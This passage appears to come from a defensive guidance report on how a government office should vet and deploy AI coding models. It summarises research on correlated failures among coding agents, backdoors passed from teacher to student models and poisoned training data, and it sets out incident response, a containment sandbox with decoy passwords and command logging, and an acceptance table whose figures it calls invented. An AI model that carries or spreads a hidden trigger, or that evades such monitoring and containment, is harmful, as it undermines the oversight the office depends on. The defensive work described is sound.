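Comparison helps more with calculations in software. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents write the same missile-interception program and ran the 48 versions that passed an initial check on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found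 a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems, where voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That gain was less than half of what independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote every version.

Voting compares only the programs' outputs, so it won't reveal a missing permission check unless a test attempts something the check should block. To find security flaws, the second model should review the first model's code.

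Those studies measured ordinary errors, but two models could also share a planted backdoor if they descend from the same parent or their developers collected the same poisoned pages. One model could also pass a backdoor to the other. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student model, built on the same base model, only on number sequences from the teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. Ordinary backdoors often fail to pass through a teacher's text, but *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* describes earlier work that overcame this by combining several common words into one trigger.

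Draganov and colleagues made poisoned datasets that worked across model families, so using two models with different ancestry is no protection if both learn from the same bad data. The office should therefore avoid fine-tuning both models on the same archive. A deceptive code repository could also mislead two clean models at once.

### When a supplier reports a compromise

If the developer tells the office that someone tampered with a model already in use, the office should first suspend the model's access to tools and switch urgent work to the replacement. It should also keep a sealed copy of the weights and logs for investigators. What else the office withdraws depends on where the compromise entered.

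| Where the compromise entered | What the office should treat as affected |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Every version trained on that data, and everything fine-tuned from those versions |
| A later stage of training | Versions made during or after that stage |
| The stored or published file | Copies with the altered file's hash, and anything fine-tuned from them |
| An adapter | That adapter and any model it was merged into |
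| The office's own training records | Every model or adapter trained on those records |

Models trained on a suspect model's answers also need checking. An adapter trained on a compromised base may contain nothing harmful itself, but the office should retrain it on a clean base, after checking whether the compromised model produced any of the training labels.

Product names are too vague for this search because versions of the same model can behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers on subjects sensitive in China, while a version hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. The office's logs should record the hashes of the weights, adapter and chat template used for each answer, along with the standing instructions, the documents the model read and any commands it ran.

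If the developer knows the trigger, the office can search its stored inputs and find the 12 reports that contained it. If not, the office can run old inputs through a clean model and investigate where the outputs differ, starting with cargo it released and code still in service. Labels on code changes should show which model helped write them, though programmers may since have copied the code elsewhere. The office should replace every password the agent could have read and tell partner agencies which reports to recheck.

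Isolation slows the response because the warning arrives on an unclassified network and the office may be unable to send its classified logs back to the developer. The contract should therefore require the developer to supply its detection test in a form the office can run itself. The office can rehearse by picking an old version of the model and timing how long staff take to list everything it produced. The office should audit the replacement model before restoring any tools.

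### A worked acceptance decision

The coastguard office now wants a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model to help nine programmers maintain its patrol-scheduling software. It has trained an adapter on 4,000 past code changes, and the model and adapter will run on its isolated network. All the results below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Still unknown | Permission that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
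| The files came from the developer | A valid signature made when training ended, and matching hashes after transfer | Whether the training data was clean | Install this exact version |
| Loading the files runs no hidden code | Weight-only files, the office's own loading software and a reviewed chat template | What the weights have learned | Run it on a separate server |
| The model and its reviewer have different ancestry | Both developers' records, and a lineage test that found no match | Whether they share training text | Use the second model to help review code |
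| Mentioning the office does not make the code much worse | 15% of 1,000 answers flawed with its name and folder paths, 14% of 1,000 without | A rise of up to about four points, or a different trigger | Suggest code, with human review |
| Scans found no trigger | No alarms before or after fine-tuning | Backdoors that the scans can't detect | No unreviewed code in service |
| The adapter does not readily repeat secrets | Low exposure for 20 planted secrets | Whether a better prompt would extract a real one | Access only for staff cleared for the training data |

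The office accepts the model as an assistant that suggests code in an editor. The model can't change the code repository or run anything. One programmer reviews ordinary changes, while two review anything that handles logins, encryption or files leaving the network, and testers attack those parts before release. About one answer in seven is flawed even without a trigger, so the office would need most of this review even for an uncompromised model. Approval ends after six months, or as soon as anyone changes the weights, adapter, template or standing instructions.

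The office would have rejected the files if the signature check had failed. If the model had written much worse code when prompts mentioned the office, the office could have removed its name from them and repeated the test. But an agent that reads the office's folders would still have been too risky.

The decision changes if the model may run commands, because a command can do damage before anyone reviews it. The missed backdoor then matters much more, since even a backdoor that works on 2% of exposures would probably work at least once in 50 independent exposures. The office refuses to let the model run commands on programmers' machines or on systems in use.

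The office does allow the agent to run commands inside a temporary container that holds a copy of one code repository and fake patrol records. The container has no real passwords, network connection or DNS lookups, and the office deletes it after each task. Software outside the container logs every command and raises an alarm if the agent uses a decoy password. Only a proposed code change can leave the container, as text, and it goes through the same review as before.

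Confining the agent to a container with fake records makes it less useful. It can't install a missing package or test its work against the real database, so someone has to maintain the container's software and records. A person could approve each command instead, but 200 approvals a day at 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes, and people who approve that many soon stop reading them. Three months without an incident would not justify giving the agent real passwords, because a compromised model may not have encountered its trigger yet.
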